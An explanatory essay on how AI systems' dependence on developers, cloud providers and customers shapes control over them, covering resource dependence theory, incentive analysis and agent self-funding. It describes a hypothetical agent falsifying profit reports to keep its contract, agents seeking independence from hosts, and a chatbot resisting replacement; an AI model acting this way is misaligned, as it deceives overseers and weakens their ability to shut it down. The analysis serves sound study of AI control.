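# How Dependence on Host Organizations for Compute and Revenue Shapes the Incentives of AI Systems

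## What AI systems need from organizations, and what organizations need from them

AI systems run on specialised computer chips. Organizations own these chips, pay for the electricity and decide which programs may use the chips. A host organization is any organization that supplies an AI system with compute (computing capacity), money or a place to work. It may be the developer, which trains the model and decides whether to keep offering it, a cloud company that rents out data centers, or a business that uses the system in its daily work. Hosts also need AI systems. A bank that uses an AI system to answer customer letters needs something to keep answering them, and the developer needs the bank's fees.

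People who study AI disagree about how this two-way dependence affects human control. Some think the host keeps control because a system cannot run without what the host provides. Others expect organizations to build so much of their work around a system that nobody dares remove it, even if the system has no goal of staying in use. Still others expect AI systems to start acting to keep themselves in use, because developers and customers keep the systems that serve them well and drop the rest.

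### The supply chain

Several companies usually stand between the chip factory and the person using an AI system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces these companies with a language model that read more than 13,000 public documents and recorded who supplies whom. The chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. These companies can refuse to sell, and governments can block sales. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia got permission to sell them in China.

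OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory rely on their parent companies, which have enormous fleets of chips. Both cloud providers and parent companies can refuse a laboratory capacity or give it to someone else.

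Investors supply the money for all this, and they can change their minds. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was calling that figure "never a commitment", and the deal under discussion had shrunk to roughly $20 billion.

Further along the chain, the developer supplies access to a model, which it can price, restrict or end. The firm that deploys the model supplies the tasks, data and passwords, and pays the fees. IBM, for instance, has built OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use for clients. Users at the end of the chain bring business and can take it elsewhere. Regulators are outside the chain but control permission to operate. Britain's competition authority, for example, has given Google's search business, including its AI features,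 a status that allows stricter rules.

Few companies hold the scarce inputs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Cen and colleagues measured concentration in their network with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every company's squared share of reported deals. They found 740 companies in chips and compute, but activity was as concentrated as it would be with only 18 equally active companies. For models, they found 1,204 companies, with concentration equivalent to 28 equally active ones. These numbers are rough because they measure deals rather than money and the search started from 36 large model companies. Cen and colleagues think revenue figures would probably show more concentration.

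Suppliers also need their customers. Four or five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that when a cloud company resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays it for the compute and also gives it a share of the revenue, so the cloud company has two reasons to want the models to sell. This does not make any one developer indispensable, since a cloud company that lost one could look for other customers, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories.

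### Instances, versions and product lines

The word "system" can refer to things at three levels. A running instance is one copy of a model working on one job, such as a single conversation. A model version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produced, sold under a name like Claude Opus 4.5. A product line with its supplier is the full series of versions and the company behind them, such as Claude and Anthropic or ChatGPT and OpenAI.

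A human employee has one body, so these levels coincide. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. It also asks what would count as a shutdown from the system's perspective. If all instances of a version share the same goals, ending one conversation barely affects the pursuit of those goals, because many other copies continue. If each conversation has its own goals, ending it stops the only thing pursuing them.

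People often treat evidence about one level as evidence about another. An experiment in which a chatbot tries to prevent its own replacement concerns one instance in a test, so it cannot show that any company would struggle to drop the product. Similarly, a hospital's inability to leave its software supplier does not show whether the software would resist being replaced. A company can also keep its customers after retiring a version of its product. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public list, records that the company notified customers on September 30, 2026 and retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement. Customers who followed that recommendation continued to pay Anthropic.

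The term "shutdown" also requires careful use. An emergency halt stops the instances that are running at the time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for the company's research computers that cuts off model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to that version fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the same models on their platforms, so Anthropic does not decide alone. Anthropic retires models to limit costs, and its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the expense of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. The company also promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, so it could bring a retired model back.

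A customer or a government can decide to remove a supplier. If a city council cancels its contract with a developer, it loses every version of the developer's models at once, while other customers keep using them. The council then has to get its work done some other way. Being able to halt a model in 35 seconds is reassuring about runaway output, but it doesn't affect whether the council can issue parking permits the next day.

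### Dependence and power

Cen and colleagues' statement that "dependencies create power" restates an idea from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation, and he objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's dependence on B as rising with how much A has invested in goals that B can help or hinder, and falling with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, taking into account what A would give up by doing so. In his example, a home builder depends more on a lender the more he wants the house, and less if other lenders have money to offer. Emerson claimed only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to be worked out by measurement.

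He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome, and then set the two ideas equal:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and the reverse. Two equal dependences do not cancel out, since each party can still exert a great deal of control over the other. (Later researchers measured the gap between the two dependences separately from their total.)

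A hypothetical insurer buys an AI system to settle nine in ten of its claims. In the first year, two rival products could do the job and the insurer still employs forty claims handlers. It has a lot at stake but could easily replace the system, so its dependence is modest. Three years later, the handlers have left, and the payment and fraud software accepts only the format this system produces. The insurer's dependence has risen, even if nobody planned it, and by Emerson's equation the supplier's power over it has risen too. The supplier can raise its price or refuse a change to the contract, and the insurer will put up with more than it would have in the first year.

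Emerson listed four changes that would make such a relation more equal. In this case, the insurer can need less from the system by leaving some claims to people, or it can sign up a second supplier. It can also become a customer the supplier badly wants to keep, or bargain jointly with other insurers so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell.

Dependence on the insurer differs for the supplier, the model version and the running instance. The supplier depends on the insurer to the extent that the insurer's fees matter to it and other buyers are hard to find, so it depends little if those fees are a hundredth of its revenue. The model version has many other customers, but the running instance serves only the insurer and stops when the insurer closes the account.

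Dependence in Emerson's sense requires a party with goals, although he counted rewards obtained unconsciously as well as those consciously sought. The instance's need for what the insurer supplies therefore doesn't by itself show that the insurer has enormous power over it. Cutting off the electricity stops a water pump or any other powered machine, but threatening to do so changes the behavior only of a machine that pursues something and can take the threat into account. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already meet that condition. They argue that such an agent needs compute whatever its goal, so control over resources gives people leverage over what it does. Their argument depends on the agent having reasonably stable goals, and they concede that it is hard to tell which collection of instances has them.

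### Incentives and motivations

An incentive is a feature of a situation that makes some action beneficial, whether or not anyone responds to it. A motivation is something inside a system that steers it towards an outcome. A sales commission gives all the salespeople in a store the same incentive to sell more, but some of them are more motivated to go home early.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives formally using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility (the score it tries to maximise), and others for facts about the world, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could improve its score by influencing that variable.

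Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy, and X alone is changed to the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has a control incentive over X if this changes expected utility for every optimal policy. Formally, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], given what the agent has observed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) limits control incentives to things the agent can affect, because an incentive should help predict behavior. A trading program might profit from lower interest rates, but it has no control incentive over them if it cannot affect them.

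Suppose an AI agent handles a firm's wholesale trade and writes the profit report, and the firm renews the agent's contract each quarter if reported profit reaches $10 million. If the agent trades honestly, it earns $8 million, reports $8 million, and loses the contract. If it spends $1 million on falsifying the accounts, real profit falls to $7 million, but the agent reports $10 million and the firm renews. The renewed contract brings in another $8 million next quarter.

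If the developer has built the agent to maximise this quarter's real profit, the agent's decision affects its score through real profit. No arrow leads from reported profit or renewal to the score. Honest trading scores 8, compared with 7 for the alternative. Changing the report alone would leave the score at 8, so the agent has no control incentive over the report.

If the score covers two quarters, renewal affects it through next quarter's profit. Honest trading yields 8 and false accounts yield 7 + 8 = 15, so the best policy is to falsify. The test resets the report to the $8 million that honest trading would have produced and changes nothing else directly. The firm then does not renew, and the score falls from 15 to 7. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over both the report and the renewal, even though staying under contract is not itself part of its score.

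Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. Lowering the renewal bar to $8 million would remove the incentive in this example without changing any arrow, because honest trading would then secure the contract too. Having an outside auditor write the report would remove the direct arrow from decision to report. The path through real profit would remain, so the agent might still benefit from renewal, but it could secure renewal only by trading better. Whether wanting renewal is harmful therefore depends on what besides real profit can produce it.

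The method has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues state. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, it requires someone to know the causal arrows, and it works poorly when those arrows change over time. It also assumes an agent that maximises a known score. Training may leave a language model with some other aim, or with none that outlasts the task, and finding out which requires experiments on the model because the contract does not show it.

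The incentives behind the product line are much clearer. The supplier's managers and sales staff consciously want customers to renew, and they can design the product to make leaving expensive, whatever goes on inside the model.

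## What studies of firms found about unequal and mutual dependence

Management researchers studied suppliers and customers who cannot easily leave each other long before any of those firms bought or sold AI. Much of this work builds on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organization needs things that other organizations control, such as materials, credit or customers. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, its managers try to keep getting these things while giving the other organizations as little power over them as possible. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, point out that this view was far from the economics of the time, because Pfeffer and Salancik thought that managers wanted their organization to survive and the freedom to run it, and that power often explained company strategy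 better than profit did.

Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors and its supplier of car bodies, Fisher Body. General Motors couldn't easily buy that many bodies elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of that size, so each had power over the other.

Managers can respond to dependence in several ways, some more binding than others. The least binding is to keep a second supplier. Joining a trade association limits a firm's freedom a little, and an alliance or joint venture limits it more. (Davis and Cobb count minority investments as alliances, so Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would be one.) A firm can also give an important supplier or customer a seat on its board, hoping that the new board member will then want the firm to survive. The most binding response is to buy the other company. According to Davis and Cobb, the theory advises managers to choose the least binding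 arrangement that brings enough certainty and independence.

Organizations do behave roughly this way, but the pattern is weak. Drees and Heugens, in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, combined the results of 147 studies. More dependent organizations formed more alliances, joint ventures and board ties, brought more work in-house and merged more often. The average correlations ranged from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for board ties, so dependence explained at most about 3% of the variation in any of these behaviors.

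Drees and Heugens also asked whether these arrangements left organizations freer to make their own decisions. Alliances and board ties did to some extent, with coefficients of about 0.2, meaning that one standard deviation more of the arrangement went with a fifth of a standard deviation more freedom. The coefficient was only 0.04 for work brought in-house, and close to zero for joint ventures and mergers. Drees and Heugens think mergers, the most drastic remedy, brought so little freedom because buying a supplier ends one dependence but commits money that the buyer can't easily get back.

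### Four ways to even out a relationship

Emerson, whose definition of dependence Pfeffer and Salancik borrowed, thought that unequal relationships were unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its power and the weaker party then looks for ways to limit it. Since dependence has two factors and a relationship has two parties, he concluded that exactly four changes could restore the balance. All four shrink the gap between the two parties' dependence on each other, which later researchers call the power imbalance, but they have different effects on the total, or mutual dependence.

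| Change | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker party wants less of what the stronger one supplies | Falls | Falls |
| The weaker party finds other sources | Falls | Falls |
| The stronger party comes to value the weaker one more | Falls | Rises |
| The stronger party loses its alternatives to the weaker one | Falls | Rises |

Suppose a hospital depends heavily on a company that sells it an AI system for reading scans. If the hospital keeps enough radiologists to do part of the work, the company has less power over it and the two could separate more easily. The hospital could instead become the company's showcase customer, whose departure would embarrass the company in front of other buyers. That would also strengthen the hospital's bargaining position, but each side would lose more if they separated. A hospital that wants to be able to drop the system should therefore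 prefer keeping radiologists.

Emerson associated the fourth change with coalitions, such as customers who bargain together. *Structural power, corporate strategy, and performance*, a 2020 study of American businesses over a decade, describes weaker firms that take an indirect approach by buying a company on which their powerful supplier or customer depends. It reports that these purchases often improve the buyers' finances.

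Emerson distinguished all four changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the other's demands hurts less. If the AI company insisted on keeping patients' scans for longer than the hospital's privacy rules allow, the hospital could rewrite its rules, and after a year or two its staff might stop minding. But the hospital would still be just as dependent on the company, with no more power to resist its next demand.

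### Separating the gap from the total

Pfeffer and Salancik used a single concept, interdependence, for both the difference between two organizations' dependence on each other and the sum of that dependence. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Jan Piskorski argued in 2005 that combining the two hid their opposite effects. In a passage that Drees and Heugens quote, Casciaro and Piskorski called resource dependence theory "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research".

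They illustrated this with mergers. In a very unequal relationship, the weaker firm has good reason to want a merger, since it would escape the other's power. The stronger firm already gets favourable terms and would give up that advantage by merging. When two firms depend heavily on each other, both lose if the relationship breaks down, so both have a reason to merge and the weaker one has something to bargain with.

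To test such an argument, researchers need to score how much each side depends on the other. Davis and Cobb describe how to calculate these scores for whole industries from US government figures. Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from and sells to every other, which indicates how much the trade matters. Concentration figures show whether a few companies dominate an industry, which indicates how hard it would be to find an alternative. Casciaro and Piskorski added each pair of industries' two dependence scores to get mutual dependence and took the difference to get power imbalance. They then studied mergers between companies in different US industries from 1985 to 2000. Davis and Cobb report that mutual dependence encouraged mergers and power imbalance discouraged them.

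The two quantities can diverge, as in the case of the hypothetical insurer whose claims handlers left. Suppose it buys its system from a small AI supplier. In a purely illustrative formula, each party's dependence is the share of its business at stake multiplied by the difficulty of replacing the other party, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's dependence on supplier | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
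| Supplier's dependence on insurer | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Power imbalance (difference) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mutual dependence (sum) | 0.23 | 1.26 |

The insurer's dependence is 0.9 because the system settles nine in ten of its claims, and the system becomes harder to replace once the claims handlers have gone. The supplier neglects its other customers, and the insurer's share of its revenue grows from 10% to 60%. The gap between the two companies' dependence has hardly changed, but their total dependence has grown more than fivefold, and either company could now seriously damage the other by leaving. Looking only at the balance of power would miss this change. If Casciaro and Piskorski are right, the two companies are much more likely to merge than they were in the first year.

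If the insurer instead buys from a large developer, and its fees are 1% of the developer's revenue, the insurer's dependence in the fourth year is still 0.72, but the developer's is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The power imbalance is 0.715. The insurer would very much like some influence over the developer, but the developer has little reason to give it any.

This case also shows a weakness in the measure, because a high sum doesn't mean that each party depends heavily on the other. The sum here is 0.725, more than three times the first-year total for the insurer and the small supplier, although almost all of the dependence is on one side. Multiplying the scores instead gives about 0.004, compared with 0.39 for the insurer and the small supplier in year 4. Anyone using the sum should therefore also look at the two scores separately.

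### How firm is the merger result?

Patterns found across industries may not hold for individual companies. Davis and Cobb give an example from Pfeffer and Salancik's book, which reported more board ties between competitors in more concentrated industries, although US law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The pattern probably arose because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped the drug company Merck with the cosmetics company Revlon. Casciaro and Piskorski's analysis of mergers between industries has a similar problem, since two industries can be heavily dependent on one another even if the companies that merge have hardly traded with each other.

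A 1997 replication of Pfeffer's original merger analysis used more precise methods. It again found that dependence had a statistically significant effect on mergers, but dependence explained far less than it had in the original.

Economists have another explanation for why trading partners merge. Ahern and Harford (2014) found more mergers between industries with stronger customer-supplier ties, even after allowing for size, valuation, concentration and other differences. They think companies with complementary assets merge because no contract can cover everything that might go wrong. Merging for this reason would produce many of the same mergers as mutual dependence, even if the companies weren't concerned with power.

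Drees and Heugens found no sign across their 147 studies that power imbalance and mutual dependence have opposite effects. Each had an average correlation of 0.10 with forming some arrangement. This doesn't refute Casciaro and Piskorski, because the average covers alliances, board ties and work brought in-house as well as mergers. A weaker firm that can't persuade its powerful supplier to merge may still form an alliance with a second supplier. Power imbalance may therefore discourage only mergers, where the stronger party has to agree to give up its advantage.

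The distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance also seems to matter after a merger. Wu and colleagues studied acquisitions by US firms to learn when buying a company with similar technology leads to more innovation. Mutual dependence between the companies strengthened the benefit, and power imbalance weakened it. The effect of mutual dependence lasted, but the effect of power imbalance faded.

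### What dependence does to a working relationship

Most firms that depend on each other never merge, so it matters how they treat each other as separate companies. Ford and Chrysler once seemed to strongly support the view that firms profit from power over their partners, because American carmakers kept many suppliers and played them off against each other for lower prices. Researchers held 37 interviews at the two companies and then surveyed their parts buyers, 131 of whom replied. The final analysis covered 151 relationships with 113 outside suppliers.

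The buyers reported how hard it would be to switch suppliers, what share of a part they bought from each one, and whether losing their business would cause the supplier a financial crisis. They also used a seven-point scale to compare the supplier with the best alternative on price, quality, defects and several other points. The researchers expected carmakers to do better when they were less dependent than the supplier and worse when they were more dependent, but the results supported neither prediction.

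Mutual dependence had the clearest benefit. A one-point increase in it, slightly more than one standard deviation, raised the supplier's rating by 0.57 points (standard error 0.22). A one-point increase in the carmaker's advantage, about two standard deviations, lowered the rating by 0.30 points (standard error 0.15). The supplier's advantage had no clear effect (0.21 points, standard error 0.18).

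Carmakers and suppliers who depended on each other did more design and cost-cutting work together and exchanged more accurate and timely information. The joint work and better information accounted for much of the benefit. Trust did not rise reliably with mutual dependence, so the companies seem to have worked well together because they had to. One manager had concluded that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run", and the researchers suspect that carmakers who squeezed weaker suppliers got a larger share of shrinking joint gains.

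Suppliers that had more power, in Emerson's sense, rarely used it. Most were small companies dealing with very large ones, and many were afraid to try or couldn't spare the money and management time.

Performance also affected dependence. Once the researchers took joint work or information quality into account, better performance predicted greater mutual dependence, presumably because buyers gave good suppliers more of their business. Their method estimates both effects at once, but it relies on assumptions about which outside factors affect only one of them. They also heard only from the carmakers, so they can't say whether suppliers benefited. They looked for a level beyond which further dependence does harm and found none, though they thought their sample contained few very dependent pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about a customer that would collapse without its supplier.

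Piskorski and Casciaro, in *Social Forces*, offer a more general explanation of why extra power can leave a firm worse off. A powerful firm takes a larger share of the gains from each exchange, but its partner feels unfairly treated and trades less often. To use invented numbers, suppose two firms trade ten times a year, together gain 10 each time and split the gains equally, so each ends up with 50. If one becomes strong enough to take 70% and the other then trades only six times, the stronger firm gets 70% of 60, or 42. Piskorski and Casciaro expect the loss of trade to become steeper as mutual dependence grows, so that beyond some level the stronger firm would have been better off as an equal. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 support this prediction.

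When two advertising agencies merge, a client that used both loses an alternative and becomes more dependent on the combined firm. Michelle Rogan and Henrich Greve predicted that such clients would withdraw, depending on how many alternatives they had, how valuable the relationship was and how it had gone in the past. In *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, they report that shared clients did react to mergers, and that their reactions varied with the characteristics of the agencies and clients. In *How Shared Interests Can Break Mergers*, Greve explains that a client may see the agency as trying to gain power over it. He also describes research showing that agencies that merged because they shared clients later lost clients and earned less from each one that stayed.

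Rogan (2012), in *Too close for comfort?*, found that clients with closer relationships to their agency were generally less likely to leave after an acquisition. Building close relationships beforehand can therefore help a supplier keep its customers through a change they dislike. Customers, in turn, are better off preparing to leave before they have a reason to.

### Which findings apply to AI

Developers, cloud companies and chip makers are firms with owners, sales targets and contracts, so much of this research applies to them directly. A customer that buys from two developers would become more dependent if the two merged, and would have the same reason to withdraw as the advertising clients had. Customers are also likely to give more business to good suppliers, as the carmakers did. A company whose AI system does well on routine letters will probably have it handle complaints next, and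 dependence can grow this way without anyone planning it. Because the correlations in Drees and Heugens's review are weak, we should not predict what any one company will do from its dependence alone.

The finding that suppliers seldom use their advantage is less likely to apply to AI developers. Ford and Chrysler were far larger than their parts suppliers, but a leading AI developer is far larger than most of its customers. A customer such as a city council therefore can't intimidate the developer by threatening to switch suppliers.

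The benefits of mutual dependence may not fully apply to AI either. Carmakers gained largely because they designed parts with their suppliers and received good information from them. Many AI customers send requests to a model and never meet the engineers who built it. Such a customer could become as dependent on its model provider as Ford was on a key supplier, without the cooperation that made Ford's dependence worthwhile. Training its own model might help, but the customer would then need chips and computing capacity, which other powerful companies control.

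Mergers are also poor evidence about shutdown, because the supplier's products usually stay in use under a new owner. Casciaro and Piskorski's result suggests that mutually dependent firms tend to bind themselves more closely together, which might make them reluctant to separate, but their study did not measure separation. The advertising research did measure it, but a client that leaves one agency can hire another and keep advertising. This is much more like replacing one AI supplier with another than like giving up AI for a task.

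Applying the research to the AI system itself, rather than its supplier, requires a further argument. A model version can't sign a contract, own shares, sit on a board or take its business elsewhere. The developer does these things, for its own benefit. The third of Emerson's four changes could happen without any action by the model, because people can come to value a product more. But Pfeffer and Salancik explained the behavior of dependent organizations by what their managers wanted. Using their theory to predict what a model will do requires evidence that the model wants something similar, or that hosts tend to keep models that behave as if they do.

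Subtracting one party's dependence from the other's can give a misleading picture of power. If the insurer's dependence on a model is 0.72 and the model has no goals, the model's own dependence is zero, and the subtraction makes it by far the more powerful party. But Emerson wrote that power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse, and a model without goals makes no demands. Any demands come from the supplier. The insurer may also find the model hard to remove even when nobody is demanding anything. Emerson briefly considered something like this when he suggested that two very dependent parties might be "controlled by the relation itself".

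## The view that dependence keeps AI systems under control

One reason to expect hosts to stay in charge is that an AI system owns nothing and stops running when its host stops paying. People can switch it off without understanding its goals or knowing whether it has any.

Rival models strengthen the case because they make it easier for a host to stop using a system. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails can buy much the same service from several developers, so it can do without any one model version and usually without any one supplier. If the system causes trouble, the company can replace it with a few weeks of inconvenience.

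### An agent that pays its own way

A system might escape this dependence by earning money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for AI agents. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, compute and money, and can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its passwords. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds, perhaps in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earns enough to cover its costs. At Levels 3 and 4, an agent could survive the loss of any one host and adapt to changing conditions. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully independent agent exists yet.

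An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model (inference), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

In this invented example, an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It attempts ten jobs a day at $20 each, and clients accept 40% of them, so its expected revenue is 10 × 0.4 × $20 = $80. Each day it spends $30 on inference, $8 on tools, $6 on servers, $2 on transaction fees and $14 on retries, a total of $60, which leaves a profit of $20. It would break even if clients accepted 30% of its work. At 25%, its revenue would fall to $50 and it would lose $10 a day.

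An agent that breaks even no longer needs its sponsor, but it still needs someone willing to sell it computing. Suppose that after 100 good days the agent has saved $2,000, enough to run for another month without any work. If the company that rents it a server closes its account, the agent stops immediately and can't spend its savings. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point" of Level 2. An agent that rents its model from a developer has another one, since the developer can refuse its requests.

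Qu and colleagues don't think cloud companies and governments can completely prevent more independent agents. In their view, central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of such agents, because an agent could spread its work over several providers or countries. This is a reason to worry about agents that somebody deliberately releases without an owner, but it has little bearing on a bank's customer service system, which runs on accounts that the bank or its supplier controls.

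### Whether agents can earn enough

Until recently, people who expected hosts to keep control could also point out that agents were bad at earning money. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. Human judges compare an AI agent's version of each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

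The 2.5% figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

These scores allow a rough test of the break-even condition. The average project in the index was worth about $633, and the testers capped what an agent could spend on each attempt. An agent's expected fee per attempt is the average project value multiplied by its success rate.

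| Best agent | Success rate | Expected fee per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $150 (assumed) |

On these numbers, the best agent could have moved from a loss to a profit during 2026. But the calculation assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 the expected fee for Fable 5.2 would be only $83. Fees would also fall if thousands of agents competed for the same jobs.

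The index leaves out dealing with clients, which a freelancer can't avoid. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean an agent could do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Actual earnings have sometimes been tiny. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post before costs.

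Agents may still struggle to support themselves, but they are improving too fast for anyone to treat this as a lasting safeguard. Their need for a hosting account is a better safeguard, because an agent that gets better at its work still needs the account.

### Using the need for resources in law

Closing an account stops an agent, but people will often want the agent to keep working and behave better. Arbel and colleagues propose a way for the law to use agents' need for resources to improve their behavior. They would create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them personally responsible in some cases, such as fraud.

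Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The AI system holding the key could give other systems narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $100 or to read network settings without changing them. Businesses would check these permissions against a public registry before making a deal. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the action to the A-corp and its human owners.

Suppose an A-corp runs a warehouse and could save $500 by skipping a safety check. Skipping it creates a 10% chance of an accident for which a court would award $20,000, so the expected damages are $2,000. An AI system that aims only to keep the warehouse stocked has a reason to do the check, even if it doesn't fear punishment or care about its own existence, because paying damages would leave it with less money for stock and for the compute it runs on.

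But a fine, like any threat, works only on a system with reasonably stable goals, so this form of control is more fragile than closing an account. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to help, because an A-corp that gives its key to systems with conflicting goals will waste its money and close, and the survivors should be those that act like a single agent with stable goals. That might take a long time, and badly run A-corps could do considerable damage before they closed.

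Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They would therefore have the law require agents to register before taking significant economic actions, and require businesses to check the registration, much as banks check their customers' identities. An unregistered agent would then have trouble buying compute from a legitimate company, even if it had plenty of money. The agent in the earlier example would have found it much harder to switch to another server company after the first closed its account. Qu and colleagues, however, expect some people to deploy agents anonymously whatever the law requires.

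The proposal is also in tension with the original argument that AI systems are controllable because they own nothing, since A-corps would put property under their management. A system with harmful aims might behave well until its A-corp was rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. The human owners could also withdraw the money and close the company. But a court or an owner may hesitate to use these powers against an A-corp on which hundreds of businesses rely.

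### Routine retirement

Developers already stop model versions on a timetable. OpenAI lists more than thirty entries for models it plans to shut down between December 2026 and April 2027. GPT-5, whose first version is dated August 7, 2025, is due to stop accepting requests through OpenAI's standard service on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, but three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for preview models. It can shut models down sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

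A model can be retired without having done anything wrong. In an email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was shutting down one group of models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. A customer's investment in a model doesn't protect it, because models that customers have fine-tuned on their own examples stop when the underlying model does. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that six of the seventeen models scheduled to stop that day were fine-tuned. Popularity may not protect a model either. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes users fighting to preserve GPT-4o, two versions of which are due to stop in January 2027.

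This is good evidence that developers control model versions. It is weaker evidence about product lines, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, steers customers to its own newer models and so loses little by retiring old ones. Some OpenAI customers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

A government can stop a model much more abruptly. The US government forced Anthropic to make Claude Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safety restrictions. Fable 5's abilities did not protect it, but few organizations could have come to rely on it in three days. The government might have found the decision much harder if the model had been available for three years.

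### Would the host pay the price of stopping?

The main objection is that a host that can stop a system may choose not to because stopping is too expensive. Suppose a bank expects errors by its AI system to cost $2 million over the next year. If replacing the system costs $500,000, the bank should replace it. If replacement costs $6 million, the bank may well keep the faulty system, even though it can shut the system down just as easily in either case.

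Defenders of host control can reply that competition means a host loses little by stopping. Rival developers want the bank's business, so they have good reason to help it move. Their best models are also close in general ability. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored about 174 on an index combining many tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 169, with overlapping margins of error.

Routinely retiring models may also help, because it forces customers to practise switching. OpenAI advises them to send typical requests to both the old and the new model and compare the answers, speed and cost. A bank that does this every year or so will have test cases it can also use on a rival's model, and staff who remember how the last change went.

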